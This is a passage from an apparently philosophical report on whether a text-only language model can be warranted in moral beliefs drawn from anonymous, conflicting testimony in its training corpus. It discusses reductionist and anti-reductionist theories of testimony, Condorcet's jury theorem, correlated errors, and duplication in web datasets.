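Strict reductionism therefore excludes nearly all of the model's evidence about its sources, because that evidence ultimately rests on testimony. Matheson's more generous wording allows what other people write about a judge to support trust in the judge, and Fricker agrees that a hearer avoids circularity as long as she does not rely on testimony from the speaker she is assessing. The model could meet this requirement for writers whom other writers discuss, but not for the woman on the carers' forum. The people who discuss the judge would also need somebody to vouch for them.

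Fricker is not troubled by such a regress. She thinks that nobody can, or needs to, justify everything she has learned from others all at once, from a standpoint outside it. A hearer may assess a speaker using all the beliefs she already has, including those she owes to testimony. This is a modest and sensible demand to make of an adult, who has also spent decades observing things for herself. It is much less clear whether it is sensible for a learner with no such experience.

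Fricker and Matheson apply their conditions only to mature hearers. Matheson concedes that anti-reductionists have won the argument about testimony in general, because meeting a reductionist's demands requires a great many beliefs about words and concepts, many of which people can get only by believing others. Fricker describes the young child as a "simple truster", who believes whatever she understands a speaker to assert and has no idea that it might be false. A model at the start of pretraining has no language at all, so if the conditions don't apply to small children, it is hard to see how they could apply to the model.

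But the exemption does not fit the model well either. A small child trusts a few people who look after her, whereas a corpus contains the words of millions of strangers, and a reader who trusted all of them would end up believing both that putting a parent in a care home is wrong and that it is not. Children may also have more evidence than philosophers usually assume. Goldman tentatively suggests that a young child can often see what a speaker is talking about, and can see that the speaker sees it too. When her father says that the cat is furry, she can see the cat and see him looking at it. From many such cases she could learn that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. A text-only learner gets the father's sentence but cannot see the cat or where he is looking.

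One could instead treat the model as mature, at least by the end of training. It would then have an enormous number of beliefs with which to assess a new document, as an adult does, and Fricker's demand might apply after all. On moral questions, however, it would be judging new documents by views it got from old ones of the same kind. People who grew up in a closed religious community and never heard its rules questioned are in a similar position. But even they have been hurt by other people and have seen others suffer, and may have concluded from this that one of the rules was cruel.

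Matheson's last condition, that the hearer must infer the claim from beliefs about the speaker, is also hard to apply to a model. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to predict text, with no obvious step in which the model considers who wrote a sentence and concludes that it is true. A reductionist might conclude that models don't meet the condition, or she might allow that giving more weight to better sources is close enough to inferring. Whether models do give more weight to better sources is a question for experiments.

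### Vouching for a type of source

A reductionist who cannot establish that a speaker is reliable can perhaps establish that a kind of page is. Fricker gives this some support, since she calls testimony a "rag-bag category" and expects any useful generalisations about its reliability to concern particular types, distinguished by subject matter or kind of speaker. A reader who does not know who wrote a page about paracetamol may still know that such pages nearly always get the maximum dose right.

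In Bayesian reasoning, a person treats her degrees of confidence as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Goldman, have used it to explain how hearers get positive reasons for trust. Suppose there are two sorts of medical site. On a good site, 90% of the claims you can check are true, and on a poor one, only 50% are. You come across a new site and think it equally likely to be either. You check ten claims and find that nine are true.

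The probability that a good site would produce that exact record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. For a poor site it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The record is therefore about 40 times as likely if the site is good, which raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 97.5%. The chance that an arbitrary factual claim on the site is true rises from 70% to about 89%, even though you still don't know who wrote the page.

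This reductionist argument is reasonable, but it depends on two things. Somebody has to check the ten claims, which a text-only learner can do only in the limited ways described above. The page also has to be assigned to the right type. A page about vitamins may be both a medical page and a shop's page, and the two types could have very different records of accuracy. For ordinary factual claims, these are practical problems that people deal with all the time.

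Now suppose that the same site says, "It is wrong to refuse the measles vaccine for your child." This is a moral claim, and none of the ten checks involved one. To see whether the checks help, suppose that sites also divide into good moral judges, whose verdicts are correct 80% of the time, and poor ones, whose verdicts are correct 50% of the time. If this site is equally likely to be either, its verdict has a 65% chance of being correct.

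The effect of the factual record depends entirely on how factual and moral reliability are correlated. If good medical sites are no more likely than poor ones to be good moral judges, the probability that the verdict is correct stays at 65% even if you check a thousand doses. If instead 70% of the factually good sites are good moral judges and only 30% of the factually poor ones are, the ten checks raise it to just under 71%, and further factual checks could not raise it above 71%.

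There is some reason to think that factual and moral reliability go together, since many moral mistakes rest on factual ones. Someone who believes that the measles vaccine causes autism is likely to judge parents who refuse it too leniently, and a site that is right about the vaccine avoids that mistake. But much moral disagreement persists among people who accept the same facts. A nineteenth-century medical manual could correctly explain how to splint a broken leg and condemn masturbation as a vice a few pages later. Fricker similarly thinks that a notoriously inaccurate person can be right about her breakfast, and that a generally trustworthy person can be unreliable about something tricky.

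To check whether the real figures are close to 70% and 30%, someone would have to take sites whose factual records are known and count how often their moral verdicts are correct. This requires already having a way to tell correct moral verdicts from incorrect ones. The example of the masturbation manuals requires one too, so it will persuade only readers who already think the manuals were wrong.

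Edited encyclopedias probably have the best factual record of any large source in a corpus, but they contain few moral verdicts for that record to support, because Wikipedia's neutrality rule discourages its editors from giving them.

### Whether anyone can check a moral judge

Sarah McGrath argues that people lack an independent and uncontroversial way of checking moral judgement. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather. To test someone's moral judgement, you would have to compare her verdicts with the moral facts, but you can only get at those through more moral judgements, your own or other people's, which are as open to dispute as hers. If McGrath is right, we rarely have good grounds for deferring to anyone on a moral question, which would help explain why deferring seems odd.

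Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, describes how scientists judge each other's reliability. A scientist can rate a colleague against her own opinions about the subject, which Kitcher calls direct calibration. She can then use the opinions of colleagues she has rated highly to rate people whose work she knows less well. Both methods start from what she already thinks. In a science, experiments will already have corrected some of her errors. But if you rate moral judges this way, you will mostly give high marks to people who agree with you.

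Testing people on uncontroversial moral claims doesn't help to tell good judges from poor ones, because nearly everyone passes. Wise and foolish judges alike will say that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. In Bayesian terms, that answer is about as likely from either, so it leaves the probability that the speaker is a good judge about where it was. Hard questions would separate them, but people disagree about the answers.

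Michael Cholbi makes a related point that he calls the credentials problem. If there are moral experts, the people who need their advice are not experts themselves, so they do not know enough to tell whether the advice is correct or whether the person giving it is an expert. Moral expertise could therefore exist without being useful to the people who lack it.

A defender of moral testimony has at least three replies to these arguments: competence can be local, conduct is evidence of moral judgement, and we have to use memory to check memory. These replies are not equally strong when the speaker is unknown.

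The first reply is that a hearer needs to find someone who is good at judging the kind of case at hand, rather than someone who is wise about morality in general. Karen Jones's Peter, who opposes sexism but notices only the crudest cases, needs only people who are good at noticing sexism. He can check their judgment because he recognises the crude cases. Suppose the women at his office tell him that a new manager is sexist, and Peter cannot see it. Some months later the manager says something that even Peter cannot miss. Once this has happened several times, Peter has good reason to believe the women about the next man before he sees anything himself. This seems a good answer to Cholbi, because it shows that a non-expert can recognise an expert if some of what the expert saw early becomes obvious to everybody later.

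The reply also depends heavily on Peter's knowing the women. He remembers who warned him and what happened afterwards. A reader of a corpus finds thousands of posts that call some remark sexist and thousands of others that call the complainers oversensitive, and she rarely learns what the man in question did next. Even if she does, she cannot give the person who was right about him more credit in future, because she will not recognise that person's other posts. The reply therefore works only for types of writer. People on the receiving end of some treatment may well tend to notice things about it that others miss, and a post often shows whether its writer was one of them, for example by describing being talked over in a meeting in a way that only someone who was there would think of. But a reader who cannot follow up individual cases is poorly placed to judge how far such people are right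 about what was wrong with the treatment.

The second reply is that you can learn something about a person's moral judgement from how she behaves. If your friend admits her mistakes and keeps promises even to her own disadvantage, you have some reason to listen to her about your own promises. A corpus contains hardly any evidence of this kind about ordinary writers. Biographies of famous people and people's accounts of their own good deeds are a poor substitute. Writing is also a kind of behaviour, though, and a thread may show one user misquoting her opponents and another conceding a point she has lost. This is some evidence of how fair each user is, and fairness matters to moral judgement, but the evidence is not strong, since many people who defended slavery in print did so courteously.

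A reader can sometimes assess an unknown writer as jurors assess a witness. Goldman points out that a juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was there and has good eyesight, without having any opinion about who did it. Similarly, a reader with no view about care homes can ask whether a person who condemns them has ever been inside one. The answer is often in the text, and the reader can find it without settling any moral question. A writer who has been inside one meets one requirement for judging well. But two people can both meet it and still disagree, as when two sisters have visited the same home every week for a year and disagree about whether their mother should be there.

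The strongest reply compares moral judgement with memory, and it does not depend on who is speaking. You cannot check your memory without relying on it. If you look in your diary to confirm that you saw the dentist in March, you have to remember that the diary is yours and, a moment later, what it said. Few people conclude from this that memory never gives them warrant. So the fact that we can check moral judgements only by other moral judgements should not show that they have no warrant either. McGrath could answer that people's memories agree far more often than their moral views do. This weakens the comparison, but it does not justify demanding a check that involves no moral judgement.

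The reply primarily defends a hearer's right to rely on her own moral judgement when she assesses other people's. An adult who reads a hundred anonymous posts about care homes can reject the ones that treat old people as a nuisance, give some weight to the ones that show a sense of what a frightened parent is owed, and end up with a better view than she started with. She can do this without knowing who wrote any of them. Before pretraining, a model has no moral judgement to apply to the posts, and the judgement it has afterwards comes from those same posts, including the ones she would have rejected.

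## Anti-reductionism: default trust and what conflict does to it

Anti-reductionists allow a hearer to believe a stranger without checking her first, so it should trouble them less than reductionists that a model cannot find out who wrote what it reads. Matheson formulates their view, like its rival, as a set of necessary conditions. A hearer has warrant for believing a claim through a speaker's testimony only if:

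1. the speaker is trustworthy about the claim;
2. the hearer believes the claim because the speaker testified to it;
3. the hearer does not have warrant for believing that the speaker is untrustworthy about it.

The speaker still has to be trustworthy, but the hearer needs no evidence that she is. When your neighbour tells you that the bridge is closed, you can believe her, provided that she knows about the bridge and you have no good reason to doubt her. You don't have to infer that it is closed from your beliefs about her. That suits a model, because pretraining has no obvious step in which the model reasons about writers.

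The second condition is harder to apply to a model, because it assumes that a belief comes from one speaker. If a model believes that putting a parent in a care home is wrong, that belief comes from thousands of forum posts, each of which changed its parameters slightly. The closest equivalent is probably that the writers whose sentences produced the belief were, on the whole, trustworthy about it.

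### Why anonymity alone is not a reason for doubt

Suppose you are walking in the hills and find a note pinned to a gate that reads "Bridge out, use the upper path." Not knowing who wrote it is not evidence that the writer was lying or mistaken, so it does not warrant thinking her untrustworthy, and you still meet the third condition. Matheson concludes that, if anti-reductionism is true, responsible writers have no general duty to identify themselves.

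Anonymity can be a reason for doubt when someone has chosen it for a purpose. If an unsigned letter accuses a teacher of fraud the week before her promotion, you may well wonder why the writer is hiding. But a name missing from a corpus is rarely a sign that the writer was hiding. Software may have dropped a columnist's byline, for example, which has no bearing on whether she was honest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anti-reductionists Goldberg and Henderson require the hearer to be on the lookout for defeaters (reasons to doubt the testimony) as well as to have none. You would probably have noticed if the note on the gate had been in a child's handwriting and mentioned a troll. A reader of a corpus without web addresses cannot notice that a page recommending care homes comes from a company that runs them, unless the page reveals it. Anonymity is still not a reason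 for doubt here, but it hides one that the reader would otherwise have found.

### Why strangers might deserve trust

The main justifications for default trust differ in what they assume about the hearer. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid used the name "principle of credulity" for the trust in others that he thought nature had paired with truthfulness. If credulity came from reasoning and experience, as Hume claimed, it should be weakest in small children and grow as they learn more. Reid thought that children instead start by believing everything and learn from experience when not to. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* treats the principle as a rule to accept other people's assertions unless one has learned a reason not to, and these reasons can differ from person to person.

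Reid also thought that belief in what we perceive does not rest on reasoning. In the part of the *Inquiry* reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that when you see a tree, nature makes you believe it is there, though you could not prove it. He knew that the senses and testimony sometimes mislead us. According to *Reid on Testimony and Perception*, he replied that all our faculties are fallible and that we should trust them until we have a reason not to.

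A model doesn't have the natural disposition to believe people that Reid attributed to human hearers, and its training rewards predicting their words. The closest match in Reid's account to how a model learns is what he calls custom. He says that we learn to judge distance by connecting the effort of focusing our eyes with how far away an object is, until the feeling alone makes us believe that something is near. But a person acquires this habit by experiencing both the sign and what it signifies, while a text-only model encounters the words "the bridge is closed" followed only by more words. It also learns to distrust people without the experiences that teach children to, such as being told that the cake is finished and then finding it in the cupboard.

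Reid's claim about speakers may hold even if his claim about hearers does not apply. If people are disposed to tell the truth, their writing will tend to be sincere whoever reads it, though that does not make them good judges of right and wrong.

Coady bases his justification on language. He imagines Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. When one of them utters what we take to mean "there is a tree in the garden", there usually isn't one. Coady argues that we would then have no grounds for translating the words that way, so a community that shares a language must mostly make true reports. This assumes an observer who can compare what people say with what is in the garden. A model cannot make that comparison, but the writers of the corpus did as children, and if Coady is right, their reports about gardens must be mostly true. The model could benefit from this without being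 able to confirm it.

The argument is weaker for moral words than for words like "tree". Parents teach "wrong" partly by example, when one child bites another or takes her toy. If a man said it was wrong to comfort a crying baby but not to torture someone, we might doubt that he had learned the word. So competent speakers perhaps have to agree about the plainest cases, even if they may disagree about care homes. But we can imagine people who blame and punish kindness, and it seems natural to translate the word they use to condemn it as "wrong" and say that they are mistaken.

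The American philosopher Tyler Burge tries to justify default trust from the nature of reason. His Acceptance Principle holds that you are entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless you have stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) reconstructs his argument. An intelligible assertion is a sign that a rational being produced it. Rational beings form mostly true beliefs, because their perception, memory and reasoning are reliable in normal conditions. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, though you may find out that a particular one is misleading.

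The obvious objection is that lying is often rational. Burge answers that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests, so a liar is not fully rational, however cleverly she pursues her own interests. A hearer with no evidence of a special motive can presume that the speaker has none. Graham doubts that this is enough. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, and it may still be wrong more often than right, because fleeing from nothing harms a rabbit much less than staying put when there is a fox. In the same way, reason could have the function of presenting the truth without rational speakers usually doing so. Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument and doubts only that Burge can establish it by reflecting on reason, without looking at how people behave.

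Burge's argument also assumes that intelligible text comes from a rational source. Machine-written pages in a corpus make that assumption less safe, since they can be intelligible whether or not anything rational wrote them.

Burge's account of warrant creates a harder problem for a model. He holds that you are entitled to rely on a capacity if it is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions. Graham explains that, for understanding language, these include the conditions in which the hearer learned it. If you grow up among honest people and unknowingly move to a town of liars, you keep your entitlement until you have reason to notice. A model had no earlier period among honest speakers. It learned its language from the corpus itself, so it has this entitlement only if what people assert in the corpus is reliable.

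Moral testimony on contested questions cannot be very reliable. If 60% of the assertions in a corpus about whether eating meat is wrong affirm that it is, and 40% deny it, then an assertion picked at random has at most a 60% chance of being true. If the assertions are evenly split, half of them are false whichever side is right.

Anonymity obscures the meaning of general moral claims less than that of verdicts on particular people. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, describes Burge's distinction between parts of language that we understand without knowing the context, such as common nouns and verbs, and parts that depend on it, such as "I", "here" and "yesterday". "Eating meat is wrong" contains only the first kind, so a reader loses little of its meaning by not knowing who wrote it, whereas "What he did to her was wrong" means almost nothing without the names.

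### What happens when speakers contradict each other

None of these justifications entitles a hearer to ignore contrary evidence, and other people's testimony can be contrary evidence. Your neighbour tells you that the bridge is closed, and you are entitled to believe her until a man coming the other way tells you that it is open. You then know that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

Matheson thinks this puts an anti-reductionist in the same position as a reductionist. Learning of the man's testimony gives you warrant for believing that your neighbour is untrustworthy about the bridge, so you no longer meet the third condition. Matheson explains in a note that "untrustworthy" here means only that you shouldn't accept her word on this matter for now, so you could still think her honest and sensible.

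To believe her again, you need something that defeats your new reason for doubt. Matheson thinks this must be independent verification that she is trustworthy, which is what reductionists require in every case. You also have to look into the man, because you are trying to find out which of them deserves more trust. You cannot verify that someone is trustworthy without identifying them to some extent, for instance by their habits or the groups they belong to. So a hearer who knows that speakers conflict cannot, under either theory, get warrant from a speaker who is wholly anonymous to her.

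Matheson assumes that the two theories are the only plausible ones. Lackey's position lies between them but seems to lead to the same result, because a hearer who knows of the conflict would need a better reason to trust one speaker than she needed before.

He also remarks that few interesting claims on the web go uncontradicted. If that is true of moral claims in a corpus, default trust fails on contested questions, where it would be most useful to a model. The model must then identify and assess the writers on both sides, which is very difficult, as discussed in the previous section.

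But his argument has a gap, because verifying the speakers is only one way to settle a conflict. You could also walk down to the bridge and look, or ask five more people. If all five said the bridge was closed, you might reasonably believe it without knowing anything about them. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the speakers are independent, which the next section discusses.

### Two kinds of defeater

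Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that your source does not support the claim, without being a reason to believe the opposite. If the man says that the bridge is open, he gives you a rebutting defeater for your neighbour's claim that it is closed. If he tells you instead that she has been in hospital all week, he gives you an undercutting one. She can hardly have seen the bridge, but it may still be closed.

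A bare denial is primarily a rebutting defeater. Matheson's third condition mentions only the speaker's untrustworthiness, which sounds like undercutting, so a bare denial counts under it only if "untrustworthy" is taken in the minimal sense. If someone undercuts your neighbour, you then need to find out about her, but if someone merely contradicts her, any good evidence about the bridge will do.

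*Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* also distinguishes defeaters of the original warrant for a claim from defeaters of the hearer's default entitlement to accept it. Suppose a forum user writes that eating fish is wrong because an experiment showed that fish feel pain. If a journal has retracted the experiment, that undermines her warrant, but if she was teasing her brother, that undermines your entitlement to take her at her word. A reader of a corpus can sometimes discover the retraction without learning anything about the forum user.

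So the text of a moral dispute can supply defeaters even when every writer is anonymous. In a thread about care homes, one user may point out that another has confused a care home with a hospital ward, which undercuts the other user's verdict. Such exchanges usually don't undercut all the testimony on one side, though.

### How much conflict, and among whom

Whether a denial defeats default trust depends on how confident you already are and how reliable the denier is. If a single denial were always enough, nobody could learn much from the web, where someone has surely denied even that Lisbon is in Portugal. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that it is, and a stranger who is right about such things nine times in ten tells you that it is not. His denial is nine times as likely if you are wrong as if you are right, so it divides your odds by nine, from 999:1 to 111:1, and you should still be about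 99.1% sure. If you had been only 60% sure that a bridge was closed, the same stranger's denial would lower your confidence to about 14%.

One crank therefore does not defeat a settled claim, because the most likely explanation of his denial is that he is joking or confused. But this depends on the reader having good grounds for confidence before he speaks. She can get such grounds about Lisbon from maps, railway timetables and people's accounts of their holidays. If a hundred people have asserted a moral claim and one person denies it, she may have only the hundred assertions to go on.

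A lone dissenter from a moral consensus can also be right. In 1737 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, published a book condemning Quakers who kept slaves, and other Quakers disowned him. Many of his neighbours must have thought him a crank. A reader who dismisses people as cranks because they reject a moral consensus would have dismissed Lay. She needs some other reason to dismiss a dissenter, and as we saw with McGrath's argument, it is hard to check moral judges independently.

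It also matters who is on each side. A corpus with nineteenth-century American books in it contains many sincere defences of slavery. Surely these do not today defeat the claim that slavery is wrong, though on a simple count they make it contested. James Henry Hammond, who defended slavery in the United States Senate, owned a plantation worked by slaves, so he had a strong interest in believing that slavery was right. The English families who gave up West Indian sugar in protest in the 1790s had no such interest, and they made a sacrifice for their view. Matheson's remedy works here, because a reader who identifies the writers, even by type, has a reason to discount one side more than the other. If the corpus has lost the names and dates, she may not be able to identify them, or know that Hammond's arguments came from a slaveholder.

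Some conflicts disappear when the reader understands what the writers meant. If one person writes that eating meat is wrong on a page about factory farms, and an Arctic hunter with little else to eat writes that there is nothing wrong with it, they may not disagree. Losing this context can therefore make a corpus look more divided than its writers were. It can also hide disagreement, as when two people say that stealing is wrong but only one of them counts tax evasion as stealing.

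Matheson's result is about conflict the learner knows about, so it matters whether a model is aware of the conflict in its corpus. If you believe a story in Monday's newspaper and never see Tuesday's correction, you have done nothing wrong. A model has processed both sides of most public moral disputes, but training does not compare each passage with earlier ones as it adjusts the parameters. Still, by the end of training, a model that reliably describes the debate about eating meat treats it as true that people disagree. If this report counts that disposition as a belief, it should also count the model as aware of the disagreement.

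If a model failed to notice the conflict that filled its corpus, it might keep its warrant on Matheson's conditions, and a careless learner would then be better off than a careful one. Goldberg and Henderson's requirement that hearers be on the lookout for defeaters avoids this result, because a hearer who would not notice that half of her sources contradict the other half does not meet it.

### Whether disagreement undermines moral testimony in general

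Robert Hopkins discusses a broader argument that moral disagreement makes it hard to find an informant reliable enough to learn from. When two people disagree about whether care homes are wrong, at least one of them is mistaken. People disagree about many moral questions, so many people must be mistaken about some of them. Hopkins himself prefers a different explanation of what is wrong with moral testimony, that a moral norm makes relying on it improper even where it could give us knowledge.

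The argument goes further than Matheson's, which applies to a claim that somebody has denied. It could undercut even an undisputed moral claim, because people's disagreements on other questions count as evidence that they are poor moral judges generally.

McShane's thesis that moral and factual testimony do not differ in principle is compatible with a shortage of good informants. But someone who also wants moral testimony to be useful needs an answer to the argument. One possible answer is that people disagree about factual questions too, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment or whether butter is bad for you. We don't conclude from these disagreements that factual testimony is worthless in general, only that we should be careful about whom we believe on those subjects.

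She can also reply that moral disagreement is less extensive than it looks. People who disagree about care homes agree that it would be wrong to hit your mother or steal her pension. They seldom write this down because nobody would argue with them, so a corpus overrepresents disputed questions. Someone who is unreliable about disputed questions can still be reliable about the rest.

If disagreement shows that people in general are poor moral judges, then the hearer is probably one too, and she would do no better by ignoring everyone and making up her own mind, as pessimists usually want her to. This is a fair point against a pessimist who relies on the argument from disagreement, but it helps a model little, because a model has no moral judgement of its own to fall back on before it reads anything.

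One objection to comparing moral disputes with factual ones is that factual disputes often have outside checks. When some doctors and parents claimed that the measles vaccine caused autism, researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The results settled the question for most people and showed them whom to trust less next time. No similar study could settle whether it is wrong to refuse the vaccine. So factual disagreement tends to leave people with better evidence about their informants than moral disagreement does.

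But some factual disputes have no outside check either. British and American witnesses each blamed the other side for firing first at Lexington in 1775. A reader who knows only what the witnesses said should not take either side's word. That seems to be the right comparison for a contested moral claim. McShane can keep her thesis, since the same conditions produce the same result in factual and moral disputes. Hopkins's argument is still right about contested moral questions, because most of them are like the dispute about Lexington. It does not follow that informants are unreliable about moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

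### Torture for fun and eating meat

Most people need no testimony to know that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but a model that learns only from text has nothing else to rely on. Few writers state the claim outright. They call a torturer depraved or assume that a court will punish him, and readers learn the claim from many such remarks.

On Matheson's conditions, the writers must be trustworthy about the claim that torture for fun is wrong, which they surely are, and the model's belief must come from what they wrote, which it does. The model must also have no undefeated reason for doubt, and the corpus does contain apparent denials. Some come from characters in the Marquis de Sade's novels, but novelists don't assert what their characters say. Others come from people trying to shock strangers online, who give us little reason to think they believe what they write. People who enjoyed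 watching public executions were perhaps a more serious exception, but those who defended the executions usually said that the victims deserved it or that the spectacle deterred crime. They were not claiming that torture for fun was all right.

The view that no moral claims are true gives no reason to doubt people's judgement about torture in particular, since it applies equally to the claim that kindness is good, and this report has assumed that the view is wrong. People's disagreements about care homes don't undercut what they say about torture either. Default trust can therefore license the model's belief about torture, even though the model does not know who any of the writers were. An anti-reductionist should find this no stranger than a child's believing the same thing because her parents told her, and Hills reports wide agreement that children may trust pure moral testimony.

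Many writers say that eating meat is wrong, and many deny it. Those who deny it include farmers and vets, who know a great deal about animals, and philosophers who have read the opposing arguments. Most of them are plainly sincere. A model that can describe the debate has information about the conflict, so default trust no longer licenses belief in either verdict.

The model could try to restore its warrant by finding out who the writers are. This is easier for the dispute over eating meat than for most moral disputes, because many of the participants signed their work. Peter Singer has argued for decades against raising animals for food as we do now, while Roger Scruton defended eating meat from animals that have had decent lives. Both were professional philosophers with long publication records, so their credentials don't settle which of them to believe. Interests don't settle it either,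 because either side may be biased. Most people who defend eating meat enjoy it, which is some reason to discount what they say, but someone who has avoided meat for twenty years may not want to learn that she didn't need to.

Both sides of the dispute over eating meat accept that pigs feel pain and that causing an animal pain for no reason is wrong, so a model can believe these claims on the same basis as the claim about torture. It can also believe that thoughtful people disagree about whether a good meal is reason enough to cause that pain. To conclude that eating meat is wrong, it would have to reason from claims like these, because it cannot take anyone's word for it.

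## How much many voices prove: majorities, copying and dependence

A reader who cannot find out who the writers are can still count them. A corpus contains thousands of opinions on care homes and on eating meat, so a model that cannot rely on any one writer's word may be able to rely on the majority's. How well this works depends on how often the writers are right and how many of them got their views from each other.

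### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version of his theorem, in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes independence: one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right. It also assumes competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

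For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Suppose that three voters are each right 55% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. So the majority is right about 57.5% of the time, only slightly more often than a single voter. With 101 such voters the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it is right about 99.9% of the time.

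The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

The theorem needs a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral facts can meet this requirement even if they depend in some way on what people think. If a society constructs moral truths, the theorem can still apply, provided the society constructed them before the vote.

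### What dependence does to a crowd

People who have never met can be wrong for the same reason, such as having read the same misleading newspaper story about a care home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring that voters are independent because they do not influence each other. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, speak the same language, and may all be tired because the courtroom is hot. If one juror is right, the evidence is more likely to have been good, so the others are more likely to be right too.

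Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the voters are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When every pair in a group of n has the same correlation, the share of the group that is right varies from question to question as much as it would in an independent group of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. This is the effective size of the group. A million writers with r = 0.01 have an effective size of almost exactly 100. No group with that correlation, however large, can have an effective size above 1/r, which is also 100.

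If each writer is right 55% of the time and the correlation between writers is 0.01, learning that one of them is right raises the probability that another is right only from 55% to 55.45%. You would never notice this effect in two people, but it makes nearly all of the million writers redundant.

To calculate how often the majority is right, we also need a model of how the writers come to share errors. The beta-binomial model, a simple one, assumes that on each question every writer has the same chance of being right, and that this chance varies between questions because shared influences help people on some and mislead them on others. The chance follows a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with an average of 55%. With a correlation of 0.01, the chance has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Once the chance for a question is fixed, the writers are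 right or wrong independently of one another.

| Writers | Effective size | Majority right if independent | Majority right with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 84% | 76% |
| 1,001 | 91 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 10,001 | 99 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 1,000,001 | 100 | almost 100% | 84% |

In this model, the writers' chance of being right is above one half on about 84% of questions, and a very large crowd gets nearly all of these right. On the other 16%, the shared influences mislead most writers, so adding writers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With r = 0.1, the crowd's effective size cannot exceed ten, and the majority's reliability levels off at about 62%.

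The correlation alone does not determine where the reliability levels off. Suppose the writers' chance of being right was just over 50% on half of all questions and just under 60% on the rest. The average and the correlation would be the same as before, but a large enough crowd would always be right, because most of its members would be right on every question. The limit on reliability depends on how often most people are wrong, which nobody has measured for moral questions.

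Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They assume that people's chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones. But a very large group is right only as often as the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the times when they favour neither answer. For example, if witnesses lie convincingly in one trial out of ten, even a jury of a million will probably convict some innocent people.

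People who share the same evidence may well be independent given that evidence. But if the evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong, so the competence assumption fails and Condorcet's certainty no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the independence and competence assumptions.

### Copies, pages and people

Some of the dependence in a corpus is plain copying. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched several widely used datasets for near-duplicates, meaning documents that share most of their wording. About 3% of the documents in C4, a cleaned set of web pages, were near-duplicates of others in the collection, as were about 14% of those in RealNews, a set of news articles. One 61-word English sentence appeared in C4 more than 60,000 times. Elazar, Bhagia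 and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus for training language models, were duplicates.

The duplication rate is probably high for news because many papers print the same agency story. If an agency reports that a bishop has condemned assisted dying and two hundred papers print it, a reader who counts pages will count one bishop's condemnation two hundred times. These figures cover all kinds of text, including product listings and legal notices, and there seems to be no separate measurement for moral writing.

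Developers often remove duplicates before training, which helps with copies of the bishop's words. But it does not remove posts by the thousands of people who read about him and repeat his view in their own words. It can also remove real agreement. If five thousand nurses each post the same open letter against a hospital policy, a filter treats their posts the same way as one advertiser's five thousand copies. A later section describes experiments on how much repetition changes what a model learns.

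Even in a corpus without copies, the share of pages that express a view can differ from the share of people who hold it. Suppose nine users of a forum each write once that a care home can be the right choice, and a tenth user writes 91 times that it never is. Then 91% of the posts condemn care homes, although 90% of the users accept them. Real platforms are less extreme, but the Pew Research Center (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets from American adults. The median user tweeted twice a month.

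Many people write nothing. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.6 billion people, about a third of the world's population, did not use the internet in 2024. Participation is also uneven among internet users. In a 2011 Wikimedia Foundation survey, about 9% of the Wikipedia editors who replied were women. Books and newspapers extend a corpus to earlier periods, but for most of history few people could write and fewer could publish.

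This matters most when the people a practice affects are the ones who don't write about it. Residents of care homes probably write very little of what the web contains about care homes, while their children and the companies that run the homes write much more. The residents know better than anyone else what it is like to live there, and their absence may bias the crowd's opinion in one direction, which a larger corpus of the same kind would not correct.

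### Whether people who copy add anything

The disputed cases lie between exact copying and complete independence. Most people get many of their moral views from parents, teachers, churches or newspapers, and then keep, change or abandon them. Philosophers disagree about how strongly their agreement supports a view.

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, discusses how much agreement proves in connection with an old argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that he exists. If ten people work separately on a hard sum and all get 138, you can reasonably believe that the answer is 138 without having seen the problem, because the best explanation for their agreement is that they are right. But if one person did the sum and the other nine copied his answer, directly or indirectly, copying explains the agreement whether or not 138 is correct, so the ten answers are no better evidence than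 one.

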